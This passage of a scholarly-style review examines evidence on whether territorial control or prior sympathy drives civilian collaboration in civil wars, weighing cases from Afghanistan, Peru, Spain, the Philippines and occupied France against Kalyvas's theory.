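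The survey found only a weak link between control and sympathy. ISAF had rated nine of the 21 districts as Taliban-controlled and nine as contested, and the other three were under the government or friendly local forces. Support for the Taliban was highest, and support for ISAF lowest, in the Taliban-controlled districts. Kalyvas would expect this pattern, but no level of control had a statistically significant association with support for either side. With so few districts, only a strong relationship would have been detectable. Opinion also varied considerably between villages in the same district, and control may have too. To protect interviewers and respondents, the survey didn't ask anyone directly which side they supported, so it can't show whether Afghans hid more of their views under one ruler than another.

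Its best-known finding is that men who said ISAF had harmed them or their families were more favourable to the Taliban and less favourable to ISAF, while men who reported harm from the Taliban were slightly less favourable to the Taliban but no more favourable to ISAF. The estimated shift in support towards the other side was 0.42 standard deviations of policy opinion larger for harm by ISAF than for harm by the Taliban, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 0.81. Even with 2,754 respondents, the estimate is compatible with either a trivial asymmetry or a large one.

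Lyall and colleagues conclude that people judge violence by outsiders more harshly than violence by their own group. But the men's existing sympathies could also have shaped their reports of harm. The survey asked about harm directly, and a man who already favoured the Taliban might blame ISAF for damage that someone else would blame on a Taliban bomb. In the survey, 37 percent reported harm from ISAF and 33 percent from the Taliban, whereas ISAF's own records attributed 89 percent of incidents that killed or wounded civilians to the Taliban. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the survey also included damage to property. However, opinions in a village were consistently related only to the harm the men reported, not to the violence recorded nearby. That is compatible with sympathy influencing whom people blamed.

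Another approach is to ask people to choose between hypothetical rulers. Schubiger, Weintraub and their co-authors did this in Colombia with a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several traits of the options to see which ones affect the choice. They wanted to know how local norms, social networks and the provision of goods and services affect people's judgements of would-be rulers. Such experiments can reveal what people want from a ruler without asking them to declare support for a real armed group, but they can't show whether the group that holds a village won it by offering those things.

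### Tips, enlistment and votes

Researchers can count what people do instead of asking for their opinions, but control changes what people are able to do as well as what they wish to do. A rise in tips after an army arrives would support Kalyvas's claim that control increases collaboration, even if nobody's sympathies had changed, but it would be poor evidence that the army had become more popular.

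*Support for Combattants* distinguishes between public and private acts. Joining a militia or attending a demonstration should depend largely on the views people are willing to show, while passing on an anonymous tip should depend more on their private views. Tips should therefore reflect sympathy more closely than most things researchers can count. But they are hard to study because armies often classify the records, and some researchers have had to use later changes in soldiers' behavior to infer that civilians had informed. In *Civilian Harm, Wartime Informing, and Counterinsurgent Operations*, Wright, Condra and colleagues study informing itself and note that there has been little direct research on civilian collaboration.

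Suppose 40 people in each of two villages would like to inform on the rebels. The first village has an army post, and half of them find a safe chance to inform, so the army receives 20 tips. The second is held by rebels and has no phone signal, and only two people find a safe chance. The number of tips differs tenfold, although the same number of people want to inform. If the army later drives the rebels away from the first village, the tips stop because there is nobody left to report, but a researcher might mistake this for a loss of goodwill toward the army.

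In one Colombian area that the army retook, no peasant would talk to the soldiers at first. According to the journalist Juanita León, whom Matanock and García-Sánchez quote, the soldiers kept patrolling and helped with the harvest, and people began to trust them. The soldiers then began receiving slips of paper with names and the places where guerrillas had hidden weapons and supplies. Trust may explain these tips, but the patrols also meant that a soldier was nearby to take the paper, and perhaps that whoever had written it had some protection.

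Tips to one side are also an incomplete measure. Berman and Matanock point out that civilians may inform the rebels too, and that the net flow of information to the government would be a more general measure. A village that sends the army ten tips a month and the rebels thirty is hardly pro-government. Net flow is difficult to measure, however, because rebels are even less likely than armies to share their records.

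Enlistment is easier to count, but it is harder to interpret because people don't always join the side they prefer. Some are conscripted, as the Vietcong's recruits were in the areas it held. Others join out of fear. David Stoll, who studied the war in Guatemala, argues that once fighting has begun, people may join the rebels more to save their own lives than because they share the rebels' ideals. He warns that an insurgency can grow quickly without broad popular support. Opportunity also matters, since a young man in a rebel-held village who prefers the army has to get away from home to enlist, and his family may suffer for it.

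For this reason, the best evidence of sympathy often comes from recruits who joined the side that did not control their village. They joined despite the difficulty, though money or a private quarrel could still have been the motive. The absence of such recruits is much weaker evidence, because if nobody from a rebel-held village joins the army, the villagers may support the rebels or may have no safe way out.

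Wartime votes have similar defects. Even when the ballot is secret, others can see who goes to the polling station. Suppose 60 percent of a village prefers the government's candidates and the rebels have threatened anyone who votes. If only a fifth of the villagers turn up, all of them government supporters, the government wins 100 percent of the vote. The low turnout reflects fear of the rebels, and the result overstates the government's support because it counts only the people brave enough to come. In Hiep Hoa, by contrast, the hamlet chief was watching, so staying at home was the risky choice.

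Elections held before the war avoid these threats, but they show only what people wanted before the fighting. Even in peacetime, obedience can be a misleading measure of what people want. Where no armed group challenges the state, as in Tanzania, contented and discontented people may both pay their taxes and send their sons to the army, so an official couldn't tell them apart by counting taxpayers or recruits.

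## Case histories of places that changed hands

When a village changes hands, a researcher can compare the same place under two rulers, with the same hills, roads and old quarrels. In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas collects dozens of such cases from historians, journalists and soldiers. A case supports his claim that control brings collaboration only if it shows which side residents favored beforehand and why control changed. It should also help distinguish real changes of mind from the effects of fear and of people moving in or out.

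### Villages that changed sides

Punta Dumalag, a village in the Davao area of the Philippines, had a reputation as a communist stronghold. Communist organisers arrived in the late 1970s, a secret organisation governed the village, and most residents worked for the insurgency in some way. In early 1988 the rebels had to leave, and an anti-communist militia called Alsa Masa ("Risen Masses") took over. According to *A Theory of Irregular War I*, the writer Gregg Jones visited a few months later and found that the most committed villagers had fled. Most people had stayed and now declared allegiance to Alsa Masa. Communist loyalists in Davao suggested that the villagers were secretly unhappy, but Jones concluded that they had at least adjusted.

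Departures can't fully explain the change, because most residents had worked for the rebels and most stayed. Some of the same people must have changed their behaviour. But we can infer almost nothing about the villagers' beliefs from their declarations, because they made them to a stranger in a village that vigilantes had just taken over.

It is also unclear why the rebels lost the village. Kalyvas cites the same part of Jones's book for a purge in which the communist New People's Army, afraid of informers, killed hundreds of its own members and supporters between 1986 and 1988. A rebel commander in another region admitted that vigilante groups had grown partly because his side overtaxed people and mistreated some of them. If the same happened in Punta Dumalag, the rebels may have lost sympathy before they lost the village, and that may have helped Alsa Masa drive them out.

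Dupuy found that in Ille-et-Vilaine in 1795, the military balance and a village's position predicted its loyalty better than its earlier politics did. The study covers many villages, so it depends less on one visit. Earlier politics may still have mattered, since all the neutral villages went over to the counter-revolutionary rebels while some republican ones apparently held out. But the holdouts may have been closer to republican troops.

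The officials' entry for Bais suggests that a village could also change sides through sorting, as its republicans left. The officials praised this large commune for its patriotism, but warned that its patriots would have to abandon their homes, and that Bais would go over to the rebels unless more troops came. In Amanlis, by contrast, they thought they could easily win people back if they could reach them, so they evidently didn't believe that the villagers had become convinced royalists.

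These officials wanted soldiers, and blaming the lack of a garrison made a better case for sending one than admitting that the Republic had become unpopular. Opinion could also have changed between 1792 and 1795 for reasons unrelated to who patrolled a village. For example, the Republic began conscripting men in 1793, which made it enemies in much of western France.

### "Joining" in the Ene Valley

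In Kalyvas's brief account of Peru's Ene Valley, people "joined" first the Shining Path rebels and then the militias that fought them. Two Peruvian sources explain more fully what joining meant. The first is del Pino's *Familia, cultura y “revolución”* (2007). Kalyvas relied on an earlier version of this work. The second, *El caso de los asháninkas de la selva central* by Peru's truth commission (CVR), describes what happened to the Asháninka, the valley's indigenous people.

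Shining Path won some sympathy before it gained control. Between 1985 and 1988 it killed alleged criminals and informers in the settlers' villages and expelled drug traffickers. The CVR reports that the Asháninka reacted with both fear and attraction, because many regarded the settlers as invaders. In Otica, an Asháninka community, the rebels recruited a respected health worker in the mid-1980s. He won people over and became the community's president in 1987, and by about 1989 Otica had two of Shining Path's "popular committees". Women there recalled that they had to accept the new order because their chief told them to, so some of this collaboration came from deference to a local leader.

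As Shining Path gained more control, most settlers who disliked it left the valley. Few Asháninka could leave, because they had no relatives in the cities and the rebels had closed the airstrips and restricted travel on the river. In Cutivireni, people who refused to join fled to higher ground, where the rebels attacked them. *Memorias de los Ashaninka del río Ene* (2024), an eyewitness memoir, describes a small plane circling the community's mined airstrip in 1991. That September a Franciscan priest helped fly 169 people out.

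By then Shining Path had marched whole communities into camps in the forest. The CVR estimates that Shining Path held about 5,000 of the 55,000 Asháninka captive at some point, and that about 6,000 Asháninka died in the conflict. Shining Path did initially attract people in places like Otica, but Kalyvas was right to put "joined" in quotation marks, because the word fits very few of the people it held.

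The second change of side looks more voluntary. The army and the militias freed about 3,000 Asháninka in the Ene Valley in 1993 alone. Del Pino writes that once those freed had recovered from malnutrition and disease, they began helping to rescue others, because they knew the camps and the trails between them. This help was dangerous and valuable, but the valley's militias answered directly to the army and all adult Asháninka men served in them, so a freed man probably couldn't refuse. Many would also have wanted revenge, or had relatives still in the camps.

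The valley is good evidence that civilian help follows control. But after 1991, when the army began to retake the valley, people's sympathies probably matched the army's demands, so their help in that period does little to show that control can overcome sympathy.

### Moving the villagers instead of the army

Forced resettlement in Vietnam is a better test. The government moved villagers into territory it already held, so they came under its rule without anyone having to conquer their villages. They didn't choose to move, and Vietcong supporters and organisers came into the camps with everyone else. Any change in the villagers' behaviour is therefore unlikely to be explained by people moving to the side they already supported.

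A change of heart is even less likely. The surveys Wiesner summarised found many refugees turning towards the Vietcong, and many American officials criticised the evacuations for that reason. Because refugees in government territory had good reason to hide any liking for the Vietcong, this evidence is more credible than the professions of loyalty in Punta Dumalag.

Yet most refugees cooperated with the authorities. The Vietcong regarded the camps as a threat and sometimes bombed them, which they probably would not have done if the camps had been a useful source of support.

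It's less clear which part of the new situation changed their behaviour. At home, a farmer could give the guerrillas rice and a bed and warn them about patrols, but in a camp he had no harvest to share and guerrillas no longer came to the door. So help for the Vietcong would have fallen somewhat even if nobody had been deterred. Cooperation with the government may also have meant little more than registering with a clerk and following camp rules. Informing on the Vietcong would be much stronger evidence of collaboration, but Kalyvas doesn't say how many refugees did so.

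He says that the camps never became a security problem, yet in the same passage he says that bringing in Vietcong supporters reduced security. Presumably he means that the danger stayed manageable, but quiet organisers would have been the hardest people for officials to notice.

Occupied towns in the American South during the Civil War help with one of these doubts, because their inhabitants had not been moved to camps. The townspeople were bitterly hostile to the Union army and short of food, housing and work. Yet the historian Stephen Ash, whom Kalyvas cites, concludes that they posed less threat to that army than anyone else in the occupied South. Uprooting can't explain why they kept quiet. But staying quiet is the least an occupier needs from civilians, and it doesn't show that they actively helped the Union army.

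### Belief after a generation

The best evidence for a lasting change in belief comes from a town in Aragon that Lison-Tolosana (1983) calls Belmonte in *Belmonte De Los Caballeros*. Under the Nationalists, the number of townspeople who missed their Easter duties (the confession and communion expected of Catholics at Easter) fell from 302 in 1936 to 58 in 1937.

Some of the 302 may have died, fled or gone to the front. But even if 100 of them had gone, and all 58 absentees of 1937 came from the remaining 202, about 70 percent of those 202 had started to comply. Sorting can therefore explain only part of the fall. Fear is a better explanation, because the priest and the neighbours could see who came to church. The 58 who still stayed away were taking a considerable risk in a town where Republicans had just been killed, unless they were too ill to attend or had some other harmless excuse.

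The Nationalism of the next generation is harder to explain by fear alone. Kalyvas suggests that military service helped cause it. Sons of Republican families fought against the Republic, whatever they thought of it, and came home as veterans of the winning side. Having risked their lives for the Nationalist cause, they might have come to believe in it.

However, Sanmartín Arce (2021), in *De La Puebla a Belmonte*, notes that Lisón-Tolosana did his fieldwork in his own home town in 1958–60. Franco still ruled Spain, and a man from a Republican family had good reason to call himself a Nationalist. He might have spoken more freely to someone he had known since childhood, or less freely because that person knew everyone else in town. Lisón-Tolosana kept the book from appearing in Spanish for decades, perhaps because his neighbours would have recognised themselves in it.

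The anthropologist Susan Freeman found something similar in a Castilian village that also fell to the Nationalists at once. By the time she studied it, the young men's former loyalties were hard to detect. They may have faded, or the villagers may have learned to hide them.

The historian Michael Seidman reports that 80 to 85 percent of wage earners in the Republican zone joined a party or union only after the war began, and did so for practical reasons. Public allegiance therefore followed control on both sides. The Republic lost within three years, so nobody can say whether these new members would eventually have come to believe in its cause. The Belmonte study took place while the Nationalists were still in power, so it could not test whether people's loyalty would last once nobody was enforcing it.

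### Resistance inside Shining Path's camps

Shining Path ruled its forest camps for years before losing them, so people who had lived there could later describe its rule when they were no longer under it. Sello de Oro, one of its bases in the province of La Mar, is an especially useful case because the rebels began with some local goodwill. According to del Pino, people in the area fed them and went to their meetings, and many young people welcomed their promise to end poverty. In 1983 the rebels began pressing young people to fight and told farmers to stop growing food for the market. Families fled the following year. Shining Path then sealed off the area and took others by force, in some cases after killing their relatives.

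Control inside such camps was about as firm as it can be. The CVR describes guard posts and weekly password changes. People had to denounce one another, including relatives, at weekly meetings. Commanders punished people for sadness or a poor appetite, and took looking thoughtful as a sign that someone was planning to escape.

People resisted anyway. Asháninka captives hid food, and some hid their children in the forest so that the rebels couldn't send them to fight. In Sello de Oro, resistance became more open after about five years. Mothers complained at assemblies that their children were hungry and cold, and they objected when the rebels took girls of twelve and thirteen into the fighting force. Some couples decided to have no more children, although Shining Path wanted more future fighters. Even young commanders whom Shining Path had taken at eleven or twelve began to question its rule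 after starting families. This counts against Kalyvas's idea that long control makes a ruler's cause seem natural, because these young men had grown up hearing almost nothing else.

In February 1993, Máximo and Javier, two commanders of camps for people from Otica, escaped with about 187 people on rafts that the men had built in secret. About 147 others stayed behind. Until that night, an observer would have counted both commanders as committed collaborators.

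This evidence also has weaknesses. Del Pino questioned people from Sello de Oro after they had surrendered under a law that offered terms to repentant rebels, and the CVR did many of its interviews in 2002. By then it was much safer to have been a captive than a supporter. Refugees from Otica recalled that militiamen in Poyeni, the community that sheltered them, had killed commanders who arrived from elsewhere. A former commander therefore had a strong reason to say he had secretly opposed the rebels. The witnesses also disagree about what happened during the escape. Javier said he found his brother, a rebel who had discovered the plan, already dead on the beach, but others in the community say Javier killed him.

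The physical evidence is harder to dispute. Everyone who surrendered from Sello de Oro in October 1993 had anaemia, and 107 of the 184 were minors. The anaemia shows that they had suffered, but not what each of them believed. The stories also come mostly from people who got out. The 147 who stayed behind may have been loyal, frightened or unaware of the rafts.

Open resistance also grew as Shining Path lost ground around the camps. Sello de Oro suffered more than twenty attacks from 1988 onwards, and food became scarce. More Asháninka escaped in 1992 and 1993 as the army and the militias advanced. Kalyvas would expect this pattern. Most of the captives' resistance was also noncompliance rather than defection as he defines it, and they kept growing the fighters' food. This case therefore fits his claim about behaviour fairly well.

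The evidence fits his suggestion that sympathy may eventually follow control much less well. Around Sello de Oro, people liked Shining Path better before it took full control than after years of its rule. If Belmonte's young people really did become Nationalists, how each ruler used its power may explain the difference. Belmonte's veterans came home to a town at peace, while almost every mother in Sello de Oro had lost at least one child to hunger or disease.

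### Who told the stories, and which villages are missing

Kalyvas calls his evidence "anecdotal", though he also considers it substantial. Much of it comes from people who took part in the fighting. In 1943 a Soviet partisan wrote that the population of his area had been hostile when Germans were everywhere, but now stood behind the partisans. A Pakistani officer who fought in Bangladesh in 1971 recalled that Bengalis usually sided with whoever was winning. The partisan had an interest in believing that his new support was sincere, and the officer, whose army lost, in dismissing the rebels' support as opportunism. Yet both describe people's behaviour changing when control changed, and their agreement on this is more credible because their biases differ.

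The large number of similar stories is less reassuring than it seems, because a village that suddenly welcomes its new rulers makes a good anecdote and writers may leave out villages where people carry on much as before. Suppose 100 villages change hands and people switch sides in half of them. If writers mention 20 of the villages that switched and only two of those that didn't, collaboration will appear to follow control in 20 of 22 cases.

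Case histories can leave out villages that refused to cooperate, because some of those villages did not survive. Communities in the highlands of Huanta, in Peru, resisted Shining Path from the beginning. In January 1983 the people of Huaychao and Macabamba killed seven young rebels after Shining Path had murdered three of their leaders. Del Pino counts 68 communities in these highlands that disappeared under repression by Shining Path and the armed forces, and another 75 in La Mar. Displaced people began to return in June 1993. A researcher who visited before then to study how villagers behaved under the rebels would have missed all the empty villages, including those that had resisted most.

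Other communities are missing from such case histories because the rebels never managed to take them. On the Tambo river, downstream from the Ene, Asháninka communities formed their own militias in 1990 and stopped Shining Path's advance at Poyeni. A study of places that changed hands would leave out Poyeni, although its people's opposition helps to explain why the rebels never took it.

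## Evidence that political preferences came first

The people of Poyeni helped decide who controlled their part of the Tambo river. To learn how often civilians do this, a researcher has to treat control as the outcome and look for earlier characteristics of the inhabitants that predict it. Another approach is to compare people who live under the same ruler. If their earlier politics predicts differences in how they behave, control can't explain much of those differences.

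### Villages that can organise

The Philippines has unusually good records for the first approach. The New People's Army, the communist force that lost Punta Dumalag in 1988, was still fighting in the 2010s, and Philippine army intelligence officers assessed each year which villages it controlled. Rubin (2018), in *Rebel Territorial Control, Governance, and Political Accountability in Civil War*, compared their assessments for 2011–14 with a government census of households.

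Rubin used the census to work out the kinship ties in each village. From these he estimated the village's "collective action capacity", its ability to gather people and resources for a common purpose. A warning or a request for rice can reach most households quickly when marriages connect several clans, but it may not get past a few houses when families keep to themselves.

Rubin (2020), in *Rebel Territorial Control and Civilian Collective Action in Civil War*, argues that a village's capacity for collective action can either attract rebels or deter them. An organised village is worth more to rebels because it can supply food and information efficiently, but it can also demand more protection and services in return. How much it can demand depends on what the state already provides.

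As an invented example, suppose a village with capacity k, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives the rebels help worth 10k and takes resources worth sk to govern, where s rises with the quality of the state's services. The rebels' net gain is then (10 − s)k. If state services are poor and s is 4, the rebels gain 4.8 from an organised village with a k of 0.8 but only 1.2 from a disorganised one with a k of 0.2. If services are good and s is 14, they lose 3.2 in the organised village and 0.8 in the disorganised one. The rebels should therefore seek out organised villages that the state neglects and avoid those it serves well.

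Rubin reports that the Philippine data support this prediction. Where the state neglected people, the communists were more likely to control villages with more capacity. As services improved, capacity began to deter them instead.

None of this requires the villagers to like communism. They can use the same ties to warn each other about guerrillas as easily as about an army patrol. Rubin himself contrasts civilians' capabilities with the political interests that earlier research emphasised. Research on recruitment also suggests that networks can matter more than opinions. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, Kalyvas cites Peter Hart's finding that brothers made up between 37 and 58 percent of the IRA battalions he examined from 1916 to 1923. Veterans could rarely say exactly when or how they had joined. A young man with the right family or friends became a Volunteer along with them, but probably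 stayed out if he lacked those connections.

Sympathy could still help explain Rubin's results. Villagers whom the state neglects may resent it, and the better organised they are, the more they can do for the rebels. Villagers with decent schools and clinics may prefer the government, and good organisation would help them keep the rebels out. This would produce the same reversal that Rubin attributes to bargaining. The two explanations are hard to distinguish using village statistics, which is one reason his interviews with local informants in 75 randomly chosen villages in eastern Mindanao are useful.

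The direction of cause is also less certain than the dates suggest. The census took place in 2008–10, before the ratings of control, but communist organisers had reached the Davao area of Mindanao in the late 1970s. By 2008 a village's family ties could already reflect decades of marriages, killings and departures under one ruler or another. Rubin discusses this possibility as "endogenous" capacity. Another weakness is that the ratings come from one of the belligerents. An officer who gets no tips from a close-knit village might conclude that the rebels control it, when the villagers have simply agreed to tell outsiders nothing.

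Rubin's study is therefore good evidence that something about civilians helps determine who controls a place, but much weaker evidence that their political preferences do.

### Why RENAMO came to Mariri

Preferences are easier to see in northern Mozambique, where the chief Mahia welcomed the RENAMO insurgents early on. The government had put new village administrators over traditional chiefs, who saw them as upstarts and felt humiliated. According to Geffray, that humiliation was an important cause of the rebellion. Mahia's grievance thus came before RENAMO's control.

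But Geffray also argues that such people could not have rebelled by themselves. Tens of thousands moved under RENAMO's protection, and they needed an armed force to keep the government's troops away. The forest and caves helped RENAMO do that.

To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare Mariri with two other places, one with a forest and a contented chief, and one with an angry chief and open fields near a garrison. Geffray's account includes neither, but resentment of the government's new villages was widespread. If most chiefs in the region felt as Mahia did, their anger could explain why RENAMO found allies at all, but terrain would better explain why it settled in Mariri.

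### Where majorities did not decide

Kalyvas's main evidence against the idea that preferences decide control comes from places where the majority did not get the ruler it wanted. Spain is especially useful because prewar politics poorly predicted control in most of the country even in the first months, when, by his own hypothesis, it should matter most. The war began with a military rising, so the loyalties of the soldiers and police in a town probably mattered more than those of its voters. Many leftists in territory held by the right then joined right-wing militias to stay alive, and many rightists did the reverse.

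In Bosnia, Muslims clearly outnumbered the other groups but could not turn their numbers into a military advantage. Armies have also held hostile towns, as the Union army did in the American South.

The Peloponnese is harder still for the hearts-and-minds view to explain, since the pattern of wartime control there was the reverse of the electoral pattern. Kenneth Matthews, a BBC correspondent whom the communist rebels kidnapped there in 1948, told British officials that the rebels ran an effective administration over a large area, but he thought that no more than 1 percent of the people really favoured them. He had been their prisoner and was talking to their enemies, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But he also denied that the rebels ruled by terror, and he blamed their growing strength on right-wing bands whose abuses were driving recruits to them. He had seen many of these recruits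 arrive.

Matthews's account suggests how prewar votes could fail to predict control even if wartime preferences mattered. A farmer who voted for the right in 1936 and had his house burned by a right-wing band in 1947 might well have helped the rebels, but an analyst using the election results would have counted him as their opponent. His new preference would have come from the war, however, so his case would not support the claim that preferences came first.

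These cases are strong evidence against the claim that each side controls the places where most people support it, but weaker evidence against the claim that a small, committed group can win control. When the Axis powers invaded in April 1941, Bosnia-Herzegovina had only 830 communists, yet the partisans they led were extremely successful there. Those communists had formed their political views before the fighting, and their importance would not have shown up in any measure of majority opinion.

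State weakness helps explain where such small groups can grow. Kalyvas cites Angola, where the insurgency began in areas with so few Portuguese administrators that they had only the loosest control. He concedes that state weakness explains where a rebellion breaks out better than it explains when. He also quotes an opposing view from a 1967 article by McColl, that political objectives clearly outweigh terrain when insurgents choose their base areas. The two claims are hard to test against each other where remoteness and resentment coincide.

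### One occupier, divided patriots

Foreign occupation ought to be a good test of whether preferences matter, since most people presumably prefer not to live under foreigners. Yet occupiers often find it easy to recruit local people. According to a historian whom Kalyvas quotes, at no time between 1954 and 1962 did as many Algerians fight for independence as fought on the French side. (France lost Algeria all the same, so a large number of local recruits does not guarantee control.)

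Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, use the case of German-occupied France to argue that nationalism still matters once an army has arrived, but that it can lead people to acquiesce or collaborate as well as to resist. In France, they argue, competition between political camps and the international situation kept it from producing general resistance.

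People who wanted the best for France could disagree about which policy was best. Someone who thought the left had ruined the country could see the defeat of 1940 as a chance to rebuild it under Marshal Philippe Pétain, the First World War hero who headed the new regime at Vichy. That person might have disliked the Germans and still worked with a government that collaborated with them. Jankowski (1991) notes in *In Defense of Fiction* that patriotism can't be what set resisters apart, because it also explains support for Pétain.

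This makes sympathy more important but also harder to measure. A survey that asked French people in 1941 whether they loved their country would have predicted almost nothing about who collaborated, because the relevant preference was about who should run France.

Some evidence suggests that local politics shaped the violence in occupied France. In *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, Monteiro and Kocher describe a database of violent events that they built from about 160,000 index cards, which French historians had compiled with access to state archives. Monteiro and Kocher had earlier used this material to study the demarcation line. Their preliminary finding is that both German repression and French resistance in a locality depended on how many left-wing and right-wing extremists lived there. They connect this to what historians call a "Franco-French War",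 in which the right used German protection to attack the left, and the left took up arms in response.

If that is correct, prewar politics helps to explain who fought whom under the same occupier, though this may be partly because it affected who was in danger. A communist who joined the Resistance because the police were about to arrest him for his politics was acting out of fear, a motive that fits Kalyvas's argument.

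Individual careers look less orderly, and Jankowski points out that peacetime loyalties did not reliably predict which side people took in the war. Jacques Doriot and Marcel Déat had been on the left in 1930 and became collaborators, while the conservative Charles de Gaulle led the Free French. Former communists joined Doriot's party, the PPF, and former socialists joined Déat's. Jankowski also cites profiles of 18 resisters in the unoccupied zone and calls their earlier views a mosaic, though 12 of them came from the left, including six communists. A historian chose which resisters to profile, so the 18 can't show how resisters in general had voted.

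### The veterans of Verdun

All these comparisons have the same weakness: people with different politics also differ in other ways. To get around this, Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues (2020), in *Heroes and Villains*, used an accident of the Battle of Verdun in 1916 that changed political sympathies long before the occupation but left everything else unchanged.

The French army rotated regiments in and out of the battle of Verdun to rest its troops. Pétain was in direct command there from late February until the end of April, and 53 percent of French line regiments served at Verdun during that time. Cagé and colleagues argue that the timing of a regiment's service was unrelated to where the regiment came from. Municipalities whose regiments served under Pétain had voted much like other municipalities in 1914, and lost about the same share of their men in the war.

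The measure of collaboration is a French intelligence list of 95,314 people who had actively collaborated with the Nazis, or roughly one French person in 400. The home municipalities of regiments that served under Pétain at Verdun produced about 7 percent more of these collaborators than similar municipalities without that link. The difference was similar for people who joined fascist parties, German units or the paramilitaries that hunted Jews and resisters, and for economic collaborators.

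Regiments that reached Verdun just after Pétain's promotion fought in the same battle, but their home municipalities produced no extra collaborators. Neither did the home municipalities of regiments that had served under him elsewhere. Cagé and colleagues conclude that sharing a heroic victory with Pétain gave veterans a reason to stand by him, and gave their neighbours a reason to trust them when they did. The municipalities whose regiments had served under him at Verdun were already voting differently before the next war, turning against the communists in 1924 and increasingly towards the right in 1932 and 1936.

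In the two-equation model of control and collaboration, this accident changes prior sympathy without changing military strength, which is rare. If the design is valid, it shows that sympathy can increase collaboration among people living under the same occupier, but not that their collaboration helped the Germans control territory.

French historians have challenged the design, objecting more to the link between regiments and places than to the rotation. In 1914 a regiment drew its men from its own area, but by 1916 the army had mixed recruits from all over the country. Among men of the 1914 age group who had enlisted at Châteauroux and died by the end of 1916, the historians found that only 10 percent were in the local regiment, the 90th, when they died. Only 10 percent of the 90th's dead in that age group had enlisted at Châteauroux.

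The economists replied that such mixing would make them underestimate the effect, so the true effect must be larger. That is right if the mixing was random, but the true effect may then be implausibly large. Suppose a tenth of each municipality's soldiers stayed in the local regiment and the army scattered the rest at random. The share of men who served under Pétain would then differ by only about 10 percentage points between the two groups of municipalities. For that difference to produce 7 percent more collaborators, a municipality that sent all its men to serve under Pétain would have to produce at least 70 percent more collaborators than one that sent none. This is a lot to attribute to a few weeks of service a quarter of a century earlier. However, townspeople may have felt proud of "their" regiment whoever was in it, and Châteauroux may not be typical.

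A diluted effect is also easier to confuse with ordinary regional differences. France had about 35,000 municipalities but only about 150 line regiments, each tied to a large block of territory, so the study has far fewer independent comparisons than the number of municipalities suggests. The statistical tests in the online appendix to *Heroes and Villains* allow for this grouping. In one of them, the main towns on Pétain's side of the comparison had more unemployed people in 1872 than other main towns in the same department. A few differences like this will turn up by chance in any long table, so it isn't alarming, but the two groups were not identical.

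The historians also distrust the list of collaborators. It attributes 9,403 names to the PPF, which had an estimated 40,000 to 50,000 members. If its compilers had better records for some regions than for others, a gap of 7 percent could reflect where people were caught rather than where they collaborated. The voting results are more reliable because they don't depend on the list, but they show a change in politics rather than in collaboration.

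### Why men joined the Milice

Cagé and colleagues consider it significant that the municipalities linked to Pétain kept supplying collaborators in 1943 and 1944, when Germany was plainly losing. People who follow the stronger side should have been leaving by then. But in early 1943 the regime began conscripting whole groups of French people to work in Germany under a scheme called the STO, which gave many a new reason to join the collaborators.

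Members of a collaborationist party or of the Milice, Vichy's paramilitary force, were normally exempt from the scheme. Jankowski, who studied trial records in Marseille, estimates that possibly as many as a third of the city's Milice members joined to avoid it. One of them, a policeman, joined promptly after hearing on the BBC that the Germans would deport a third of his colleagues. The broadcast was meant to stiffen French resistance.

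Other recruits had equally unpolitical reasons. A peasant from the Hérault said he joined the Milice to earn money without working much. About a quarter of the Marseille volunteers for a French legion on the Russian front, and a fifth of those for the French Waffen-SS, seem to have joined simply to get away from home. One seventeen-year-old had lost his job and quarrelled with his mother and stepfather. Jankowski finds true believers mostly among the leaders.

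The STO also provides one of the best arguments that territorial control causes collaboration. Kalyvas notes that young men trying to escape it were more likely to join the Milice if they lived in a city and the Resistance if they lived in the countryside. They had the same motive, but which side they joined depended on which organisation they could reach.

Jankowski accepts that chance could decide whom a fugitive met first, but doubts that it decided everything. Most fugitives didn't join the armed Resistance. In the Jura, about half of those called up fled, and perhaps a fifth of these joined the *maquis*, the guerrilla bands in the hills. That is about 10 percent of all conscripts, compared with about 5 percent around Toulouse. A man could hide on a farm without fighting, so those who chose the *maquis* probably had some further reason. Jankowski thinks they had a sense of a common cause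 that the collaborators lacked.

He may have some of the causation backwards. Life in the *maquis* could have created the commitment, much as the civil patrol in Cotzal created solidarity among men who had never wanted to join it. Officials also described the two groups in very similar terms when they were under arrest. In May 1943 the police described some young fugitives they had caught on their way into the Resistance as passive, fearful and easily led. Two years later a court psychologist said much the same of a Marseille drifter who had joined the PPF when the STO came for him in a dance hall.

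The Marseille records probably understate how many collaborators believed in what they were doing, because defendants facing a hostile court in 1945 were safer claiming fear than fascist convictions. Jankowski is aware of this bias, and says that witnesses often supported the defendants' accounts. The defendants' conduct at the time is better evidence. Members who had joined the PPF to avoid the STO tried to stay away from party meetings. One got his name removed from the party's lists, and others kept up their contacts in the Resistance.

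Kalyvas reports that as many as 80 percent of the recruits Jankowski studied in his earlier book on Marseille had mixed motives. This makes the Verdun finding easier to reconcile with the trial records. A man might join the Milice to avoid deportation, and find joining easier in a town where respected veterans praised Pétain. Jankowski writes that Vichy absolved collaborators more than it inspired them. Sympathy for Pétain could have worked similarly, by making a selfish choice feel less shameful.

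### Who acted before it was safe

Sympathy seems to be the best explanation for why people helped the side that did not control their area, especially early in the war, when that side looked likely to lose. Between July 1940 and December 1941, the authorities in Marseille arrested 298 people for agitating against Vichy or the Germans. These people weren't trying to escape compulsory labor service (the STO), which did not yet exist, and nobody was paying them. Only 16 were unemployed. Only nine of the 313 political prisoners in a sample from Provence had criminal records. Communists are overrepresented in both samples because Vichy was keen to arrest them, but it is hard to see what most of these people had to gain.

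The same seems true of officials in the Loiret, Isère and Haute-Savoie who handed out thousands of false ration and identity cards to people in hiding. They had safe jobs and could have obeyed their superiors without attracting notice, as most of their colleagues presumably did.

Sympathy also explains leaders better than followers. Mahia and Bosnia's communists acted on political commitments before they had any protection, and the committed fascists in France were mostly at the top of their organisations. These leaders could then change the choices open to everyone else. For example, a young man who fled to the hills in 1943 could join a *maquis* only if somebody had already started one.

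Most people waited. An officer who led resisters in the Vercors, in the Alps, recalled that local peasants openly condemned his men, whom he called a "slender phalanx of phantoms", through much of 1943. Public sympathy for the Resistance grew as the war went on, but so did its chances of winning. Some of the Marseille men who had volunteered to work in Germany deserted, came home, and joined the Resistance at the Liberation. By September 1944, forged membership cards for the Resistance's army were selling for 5,000 to 10,000 francs.

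## Natural experiments that changed who ruled

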